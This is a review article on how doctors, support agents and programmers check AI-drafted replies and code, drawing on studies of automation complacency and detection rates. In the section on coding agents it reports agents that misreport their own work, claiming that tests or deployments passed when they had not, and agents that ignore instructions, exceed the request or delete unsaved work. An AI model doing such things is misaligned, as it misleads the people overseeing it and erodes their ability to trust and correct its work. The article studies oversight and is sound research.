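The study was small, the patients were fictitious, and physicians may take more care when a real child is ill. The summaries don't mention a comparison group that answered the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch, so the study can't show how many of the misses the drafts caused. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is plausible, but testing it would require varying the share of faulty drafts.

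### The draft changes what doctors say

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, did collect replies written without AI. They used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to write 100 realistic scenarios in which a cancer patient asks a question, which an oncologist corrected where necessary. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 messages in their own words. They then each edited GPT-4's drafts for another 26, without knowing who or what had written the drafts.

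| | Average length |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own replies | 34 words |
| GPT-4 drafts | 169 words |
| Drafts after editing | 160 words |

The doctors would normally have written about two sentences. Given a draft five times as long, they kept nearly all of it.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of each reply into ten categories, such as education about the illness, self-care advice, and instructions to come in for an examination. The edited replies had much the same mix as the drafts, and a clearly different mix from the doctors' own replies. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next.

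The doctors put some of this back. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists phrases such as "to come in" among their most common additions. The edited replies still recommended urgent care less often than replies the doctors wrote themselves, though the difference was significant in only one of the two sets of replies that Chen and colleagues analysed.

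Doctors also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.10 for replies written from scratch and 0.52 for edited drafts. Two doctors who both keep the same draft will agree whether or not the draft is right, so the greater consistency may or may not be an improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient, when they were supposed to use only its wording.

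The doctors made 156 assessments of the harm the drafts could have done if sent unedited, with some drafts assessed by two doctors. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was.

According to the earlier version of the paper, doctors made larger changes to drafts they considered harmful, as we would expect if their editing works as a check. But the same doctors both rated and edited the drafts. A doctor who missed a danger would have neither corrected nor reported it, so the true share of dangerous drafts could be higher than reported. Biro and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility.

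### In real clinics, most drafts go unused

Both of these studies asked doctors to edit a draft, but doctors in a working clinic can ignore it. From October 2023 to August 2024, a New York University team studied how clinicians used software-drafted replies to patient messages in a health system. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the study covered more than 55,000 messages. When the system showed a draft, clinicians chose "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time.

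That is close to the figure at Alibaba, but the three workplace studies define acceptance differently.

| Study | What counts as accepting | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Copying a suggestion or typing something very similar | 38% of suggestions |
| Ni and colleagues | Sending a suggestion, edited or not | 21.5% of chats |
| NYU Tandon | Clicking "Start with Draft" | 19.4% of drafts shown |

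A low rate of draft use protects patients and customers from bad drafts, but it is a poor measure of how carefully people check them. A clinician who ignores a draft may have found an error in it, disliked its tone or never read it.

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), clinicians who started with an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds to reply, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. In many cases, the time they spent reading or ignoring drafts offset this saving. According to the abstract, the system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Better instructions to the model raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%.

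Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, few clinicians used the drafts, those who did nearly always had to edit them, and time savings were inconsistent. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, 35% to 45% of faulty drafts went out unedited. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians in live trials could choose which drafts to use, and a changed greeting counts as an edit.

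### How far is a draft from what the doctor would write?

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked from replies that clinicians had already written. They extracted 146,000 conversations, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply, from 610,000 portal messages at an American academic hospital. They used almost all of these conversations as training data. The tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages, and no clinician edited a draft in any of them.

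A second language model estimated how much editing each draft would need by comparing it with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. Sentences that appear only in the clinician's reply count as additions she would have to make, and sentences that appear only in the draft count as deletions. The score is twice the number of matching sentences divided by the total number of sentences in both texts, so a draft that needs no changes scores 100%. If the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and one sentence matches, she would have to delete nine and add three, and the score is 2 ÷ 14, or 14%.

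Three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers averaged 10% on real patient messages without special training. Only 7% of what they wrote matched the clinician's reply. Training them on the hospital's past conversations raised the score to 14%. The models scored much higher, 58%, on covering the right general themes, such as test results or follow-up appointments. They were especially poor at asking the patient questions. Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

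These scores are for small models, and larger ones may do better. They also measure distance from one clinician's reply rather than error. The oncologists in Boston barely agreed with each other when they wrote from scratch, so a colleague's good reply might score badly too.

The scores also don't predict how much editing clinicians would do. A score of 10% implies that they would throw out most of the draft, but the oncologists kept most of theirs. A doctor may accept a long draft that she would never have written, in which case she spends less time editing than the score implies and the patient gets a different answer. The Dartmouth team left measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that a draft wouldn't help doctors much unless they had to edit less than 30% of it.

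### From patients back to customers

The doctors' detection rate can't be applied directly to support agents. Doctors have far more training, and they have stronger reasons to check because a mistake can kill someone. They also have more time. The clinicians in New York spent five to six minutes on a reply, while agents at Taobao handled between two and three chats at once and had roughly 24 seconds of active time per message sent. If physicians miss most serious errors under easier conditions, there is little reason to assume that support agents catch most of theirs.

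But many of the errors in drafts that customer-service agents review are easier to confirm than medical errors. Recognising ketoacidosis from a parent's description takes medical judgement, whereas anyone who opens the refund policy can see that the period is 30 days. Whether an agent catches this kind of error depends mainly on whether she looks it up, and we can't learn from the medical studies how often agents do.

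Taobao received about 400,000 requests a day for this kind of chat during the experiment. If one chat in a thousand ended with a wrong answer that nobody caught, about 400 customers a day would be misinformed, though each error would be minor by medical standards.

The draft's influence on the final reply seems more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on medical knowledge. In the software company's chats, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones after they got the assistant. This influence helps when the model has learned good habits, but it would also spread errors, such as a wrong refund period.

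Live chat has a safeguard that patient portals mostly lack, because the customer can object straight away. But Ni and colleagues found that when agents used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often gave replies like "okay". Agents who get less information from the customer have less to check the assistant's suggestions against.

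## How do programmers check and correct AI-written code?

Programmers, unlike support workers and doctors, can run a draft before anyone depends on it, but a test exposes an error only if it covers a case where the error changes the result. Suppose the online shop asks an AI system for a function that decides whether a customer may still return her shoes, and the draft again allows 60 days instead of 30. A programmer who tries it on a pair delivered 45 days ago sees the mistake, because the function approves the return. She would miss it if she only tried a pair delivered ten days ago, which the function is right to approve.

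Accepting code is also less final than sending a reply to a customer, as a support worker does, because the programmer can still rewrite the code an hour later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of about 6,000 sessions with AI coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote survived into commits, the saved versions of a project.

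Some errors surface much later. A shop whose code wrongly grants late refunds might not notice for months, since customers who get their money back don't complain. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a review of 67 sources, cites the company GitClear's analysis of 153 million changed lines, which projected that "code churn" would double by 2024. Churn counts lines that programmers revert or update within two weeks, so it includes ordinary changes of mind as well as errors, and it excludes errors that appear later.

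### From one line to a finished task

Farrag divides AI coding tools into three generations. From 2021 to 2023, tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few words or lines as the programmer typed. Chatbots followed in 2023 and 2024, letting programmers discuss a design or a bug over several messages. Since 2025, agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have created files, run tests and fixed what failed, with little human help between steps.

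As AI coding tools have taken on larger tasks, the point at which programmers check their output has changed. A one-line suggestion appears where the programmer is already working, and she probably knows what should come next. An agent may change a dozen files while she does something else. She then reviews much of this work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared project, which she can approve or send back with comments.

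For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about this change. One said they had at least stayed involved when copying and pasting with earlier tools, but agents now repeat the cycle on their own and "you do not think". Another described checking a few functions of the finished program without reading the code. A third looked at what the agent was doing only when something didn't work.

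At the companies that build the models, agents already do a good deal of work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

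### How much do programmers correct?

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it.

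The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code the AI generated, and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. Review and cleanup would have taken about six minutes, a little over half of the extra 11. The rest must have gone to other activities, such as writing prompts and waiting.

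The slowdown has probably not lasted. In February 2026, METR published early results from a repeat of the trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

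More recently, in October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure counts each change once, whether it is a one-line fix or a new subsystem. It also includes much more than corrections. A programmer who tells an agent halfway through to use a different database has steered the change, even if the agent had made no mistake. People may also have reviewed the other 12%, because someone can approve a change without having steered it.

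The figure is compatible with another from the same company. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that this code needed engineers' approval. The 75% measures how much of the code AI produced, while the other figure measures human involvement, so a change can count towards both. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise reports that parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

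### What programmers object to

These figures don't show what was wrong with the rejected code. To find out, Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. In about 12,200 sessions, developers used an agent inside a code editor. In the rest, they used one from the command line, where agents tend to work more independently.

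The language model GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed candidates that lacked evidence, reducing the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. An episode could have more than one label.

| What the developer objected to | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
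|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misunderstood the request | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code accounts for fewer than one in five episodes. More often, the code may have worked, but the agent ignored a restriction or built the wrong thing. In one case, a developer wanted a small database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration process. In another, "pagination" was supposed to mean numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly.

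The true share of faulty code is probably higher, because the study counts only objections that developers typed into the conversation. It misses bugs that they fixed in their editors without telling the AI. Developers are most likely to do this with minor mistakes, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because typing the fix is quicker than explaining it.

Misreporting matters most when a programmer relies on the agent's summary. Agents said that a feature worked, or that tests or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned misreporting or instructions the agent had not followed.

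In about 90% of episodes, the agent made the developer do extra work and trust it less, but did not damage the system. In another 8%, the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo, such as an agent deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

Only 1,504 episodes showed how the problem ended. In 91% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, in 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the developers' oversight. But these percentages partly reflect the method, which counted an episode only if a human objected, so mistakes that agents noticed and fixed first are largely missing.

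It is also hard to say how often developers object. Tang and colleagues found about one episode of pushback for every eight messages from developers in editors, and one for every 20 on the command line. Baumann and colleagues, whose command-line sessions are part of the same data, found that users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues discarded doubtful cases and could group several complaints into one episode, which explains at least some of the difference. All of these developers chose to make their sessions public, and developers working on private company code may behave differently.

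### What programmers miss

Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in AI-written code to measure the errors that people miss, which logs of objections can't show. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, and the checks passed. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

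Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. That is close to the 44% of planted errors that translators corrected in plain drafts and the third of faulty drafts that physicians caught. But the figure depends heavily on the defects chosen, since participants fixed 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a check of this kind:

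| Step | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code directly. Nearly everyone did some checking, but in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work. In five tasks, the participant misread the evidence on the screen.

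In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. One explained that the tests and checks had passed, so "I assumed the solution was correct". Time was a better sign of whether they had found the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they found it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably reading or thinking, which keystroke records alone would not distinguish from idleness.

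The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, although these groups are too small for exact comparisons. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they more often understood what they saw, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the tasks contained traps. Participants also seemed to pay closer attention in the task right after a visible failure, though perhaps not for longer.

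The experiment may understate how carefully people work when something is at stake. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort. On the other hand, real agents make changes far larger than a single function, and programmers on real projects do not get feedback after every third task on what they missed.

### Approval without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless as oversight. They are mainly concerned with AI companies, where an unnoticed flaw in the code can end up in the next model. They think people will lose track of AI output because there is too much of it, even though an expert could still understand each piece. They expect this to happen before the output becomes too advanced for people to follow, which is what oversight researchers have long worried about. They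 quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a company's staff, whereas existing audits examine its models, documents or procedures. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and gives the staff responsible something like an oral exam at short notice. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can explain each important part. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

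If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the team has caught up. Auditors could sample, because even a few audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty pieces fails, the same chance takes 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme, so nobody knows whether auditors would grade consistently or whether teams would learn to cram for the audits.

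Bodkin and colleagues sought to show that attention is thinning by studying pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Among pull requests where they found no trace of AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when they weighted each contributor equally. The rate fell below 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes per quarter.

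Reviewers' comments declined much more. By June 2026, reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may be giving as much attention as before, spread over far more code, which would still support the argument about volume. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so if the number of comments had stayed the same, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level.

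### Can tests and automated review replace reading?

One argument is that people don't need to read the code if tests and other AI systems check it, since software can test every change, however many there are. Some companies already rely on this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions, and wrote that Anthropic had reached it.

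Some evidence supports this. Farrag describes a method that turns a written specification of how an AI agent should behave into a set of tests. In four areas, these tests caught 86% to 100% of deliberately introduced faults, a measure called the mutation score. Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment caught a far smaller share of silent defects, but those defects had already passed the automatic checks. Agents also make good use of clear error messages. Among the episodes with a visible ending in Tang and colleagues' study, agents corrected about 20% of malformed commands themselves, compared with 3% of problems overall.

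The same studies also show the limits of tests. All 43 silent defects that participants left in had passed the automatic checks, and the passing result was one reason people stopped looking. Tests derived from a specification can find departures from it, but if the shop's specification wrongly says 60 days, a function that allows 60 days passes. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. A programmer who doesn't look at the tests also has to trust the agent's report that they passed, and agents sometimes misreport this.

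A separate AI reviewer might avoid some of these problems. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved such review adequate, and that research on AI-written critiques has aimed to help human reviewers rather than replace them. Their argument puts the burden of proof on those who favor AI review, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers miss more than people do, and the people in these experiments missed a lot.

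Checking for risks specific to the task may matter more than reading every line. Participants had done such a check in 26 of the 28 tasks where they fixed a silent defect. In the other two, they fixed it just by reading and editing the code. Comprehension audits don't require line-by-line reading either. Both the risk checks and the audits depend on someone knowing what the code is supposed to do and which cases the tests leave out. For the shop's refund function, that person would have to know that the limit is 30 days and make sure that at least one test uses a pair of shoes delivered between 31 and 60 days ago.

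## Does checking weaken as drafts get better?

Suppose the shop's AI system gets one draft in ten wrong and, after an upgrade, only one in a hundred. The support worker now sees a correct refund period nearly every time. Automation researchers have long argued that this makes her worse at catching errors, so each remaining error is more likely to reach a customer.

There are three main explanations for why an editor might catch fewer errors as drafts get better. Her attention may fade during a long run of drafts that need no changes. She may miss errors because they are rare, even when she is looking for them. Or she may sensibly decide that drafts that are nearly always right aren't worth two minutes of checking each. The remedies differ, because a rest break might restore her attention but wouldn't change her mind about whether checking is worth the time.

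A falling detection rate doesn't prove any of these, because a better system may have stopped making the easy errors, as probably happened with Yamada's students.

### Fading attention

In the classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

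After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

This experiment is weaker support for the claim than it may seem, because the participants who did worse included some whose automation was constantly poor. It is better evidence about predictable systems than about good ones. The effect also depended on participants having other work to do. Taobao's support agents handle two or three chats at once, so they meet that condition, but a translator working through one document may not.

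A later review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Checking a draft also differs from watching for a brief signal, such as a warning light, which a person can miss by looking away. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A draft stays there too, so a support worker whose mind wanders can reread the sentence if she notices the lapse.

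### Rare errors

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare than when it is common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and calls it stubborn.

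Searchers could miss more because they see less well, or because they need more convincing before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell displays with a target from those without one. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. If *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, the formulas are:

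sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% when targets appeared on half the displays to 40% when they appeared on 10%. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Applied to these averages, the formulas give practically the same sensitivity for common targets (about 2.3) and rare ones (about 2.4), but the criterion rises from about 0.9 to 1.45. The searchers could still tell the displays apart, but they had become more inclined to answer "nothing there".

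This is the usual pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when unremarkable results go unpublished.

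The shift was also larger in experiments that told participants after every display whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find seem to learn to expect nothing. Post-editors rarely get such feedback, so these experiments may overstate the effect on them.

Another study links rarity to fading attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 displays, without feedback. The T appeared on 10% of displays for some participants and on 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses that accounted for this, rarity itself explained little of the difference in accuracy. Dewis and colleagues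 still conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

Rare targets were clearly associated with more mind wandering only on displays that contained a T, which participants couldn't identify in advance. Some participants may have judged their attention partly by how the search had gone, which makes the result harder to interpret.

These experiments used letters, X-rays and other images, whereas an error such as "60 days" doesn't look different from correct text. Rarity also can't fully explain why people miss errors in AI drafts. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the errors even though 22% of the drafts were faulty, a much higher rate than the 2% to 5% used in most experiments on rare targets.

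### When checking less makes sense

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible worker would check a draft, using mathematics that the US Navy developed in the 1940s for search operations. The model needs five quantities:

- *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes the worker spends checking a draft.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
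- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once found.
- *c* is the time an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, so the worker has a 63% chance of finding the error in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each additional minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

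Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the worker pays for a repair and avoids the later damage. At the start, each minute of checking finds an existing error with a probability of about 1/*k*, so it saves *q* × (*c* − *R*) ÷ *k* minutes on average. Checking is only worthwhile if this is more than the minute it takes, which means that the error rate must be above a threshold:

threshold = *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*)

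With a repair time of 10 minutes and a later cost of 600 minutes, or ten hours, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is:

*V* = *k* × ln(*q* ÷ threshold)

As the worker searches, the chance that an error remains keeps falling. She should stop when it reaches 0.85%, because after that another minute of checking isn't worth the time. With worse drafts, she takes longer to reach 0.85% but should still stop there.

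| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 100 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the same number of errors go uncaught. The number of uncaught errors falls only when the error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops checking altogether.

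The detection rate meanwhile falls from 92% to 15%, even though the worker's behavior is exactly optimal under the model. A manager looking only at this figure would conclude that she had become complacent. To judge whether she had, the manager would also need to know how often drafts are wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

The model makes strong assumptions: a draft contains at most one error that matters, repairs never introduce new errors, and the worker decides in advance how long to check. Lijo tested the model without some of these. If the worker stops at the first error she finds, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer quite constant, rising from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. With differently shaped detection curves, the formula for checking time no longer holds.

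The most important assumption for workplaces is that the worker counts the full later loss from an error. Often the loss doesn't fall on her, because another department deals with the angry customer. If she counts only a tenth of the 600 minutes, her threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. At an error rate of 10% she doesn't check at all, while her employer would want her to spend 12 minutes on each draft. Bonuses for chats per hour, like those at the software company, could easily have this effect.

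### The cost of trusting too much

A worker also has to know how often the drafts are wrong. If she believes that errors are *m* times rarer than they are, but still does some checking, the extra cost per draft is:

*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, but an editor thinks only 1% are. She checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of the optimal 12.3, and misses 85 errors per 1,000 drafts, ten times as many as she would with the optimal time. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, including the time she no longer spends on repairs. Once the time lost to missed errors is included, she has a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

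Overestimating how common errors are does much less harm than underestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes per draft.

A worker has to check many drafts to establish that checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A worker who has stopped checking also won't notice when the error rate rises again. If the shop shortens its refund period and nobody updates the model's documents, a kind of draft that was reliable for months can suddenly be wrong every time.

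### Does anyone behave like this?

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose task was to check nine financial figures in a short brief about three companies. Another Claude model had drafted the briefs, and some contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the figures in the companies' filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

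The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine figures. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything at error rates between 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile.

In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewer knew the true rate. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

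The experiment tested one AI model following costs written into its instructions, and Lijo notes that it provides no direct evidence about people. It also did not settle whether escaped errors stay level, which is the theoretical model's most surprising prediction. In this task, nine lookups were always enough to find the error, so a full check never missed it.

Some evidence suggests that people also consider how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. But this experiment concerned the effort of correcting, and the error rate of the suggestions did not account for the difference.

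People also check less when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Better drafts can create this kind of pressure, since a company may use a model for more work once it improves. In Lijo's example, 1,000 drafts with a 1% error rate need about 14 hours of checking in total, while 100 drafts with a 10% error rate need about 21. But the worker lets through about nine errors in the larger batch and about one in the smaller. Even a worker who checks sensibly will let more errors through if the number of drafts grows enough.

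### Following the same reviewers for months

A single session can't show whether habits change over months of work. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for such a change among 400 GitHub code reviewers, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents such as Devin, Copilot and Claude Code. The data covered 11,429 reviews over 207 days in the first seven months of 2025.

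Reviewers approved 30.5% of the AI-written changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Approval rates rose for about half of the reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest. Among the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 43% in the last, with some dips in between.

Yu and colleagues expected the reviewers' comments to get worse before the approvals did. They measured the variety of words in 10,104 comments, how predictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked for changes. None of these measures declined steadily. The average comment had 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end.

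Each reviewer's later comments did differ from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, though not in any direction shared across reviewers. This comparison used a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The change could reflect reviewers becoming less careful, but a reviewer who moves from login pages to databases would also write different comments.

The rise in approvals is similarly hard to interpret. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards human-written code over the same months, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain it. But the AI-written code may have improved, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, or reviewers may have learned which tasks an agent does well and stopped giving it the others. In either case, good reviewers should approve more. The clearest test would have been how many defects turned up later, but the dataset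 doesn't record that.

The comments Yu and colleagues measured also leave out reviews in which no one wrote anything. Someone who stops reading and clicks "approve" leaves no comment, so the comments could stay steady whether or not people read carefully before approving without one.

Few studies seem to have followed the same workers for this long. The two studies of customer-service agents tracked how the use of suggestions changed over weeks or months. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people at one academic institute three times over about six months. It suggests that the slow part of their work is shifting from producing output to checking AI output, but it relies on self-reports. None of these studies counted the errors workers missed at the beginning and at the end, so they can't show whether detection declined.

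### What keeps people checking?

The simplest remedy is to tell people to be careful. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. A newer experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, is slightly more encouraging. When participants were told that the AI could make mistakes, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't told. However, it is easier to notice that a system makes errors than to catch a particular one.

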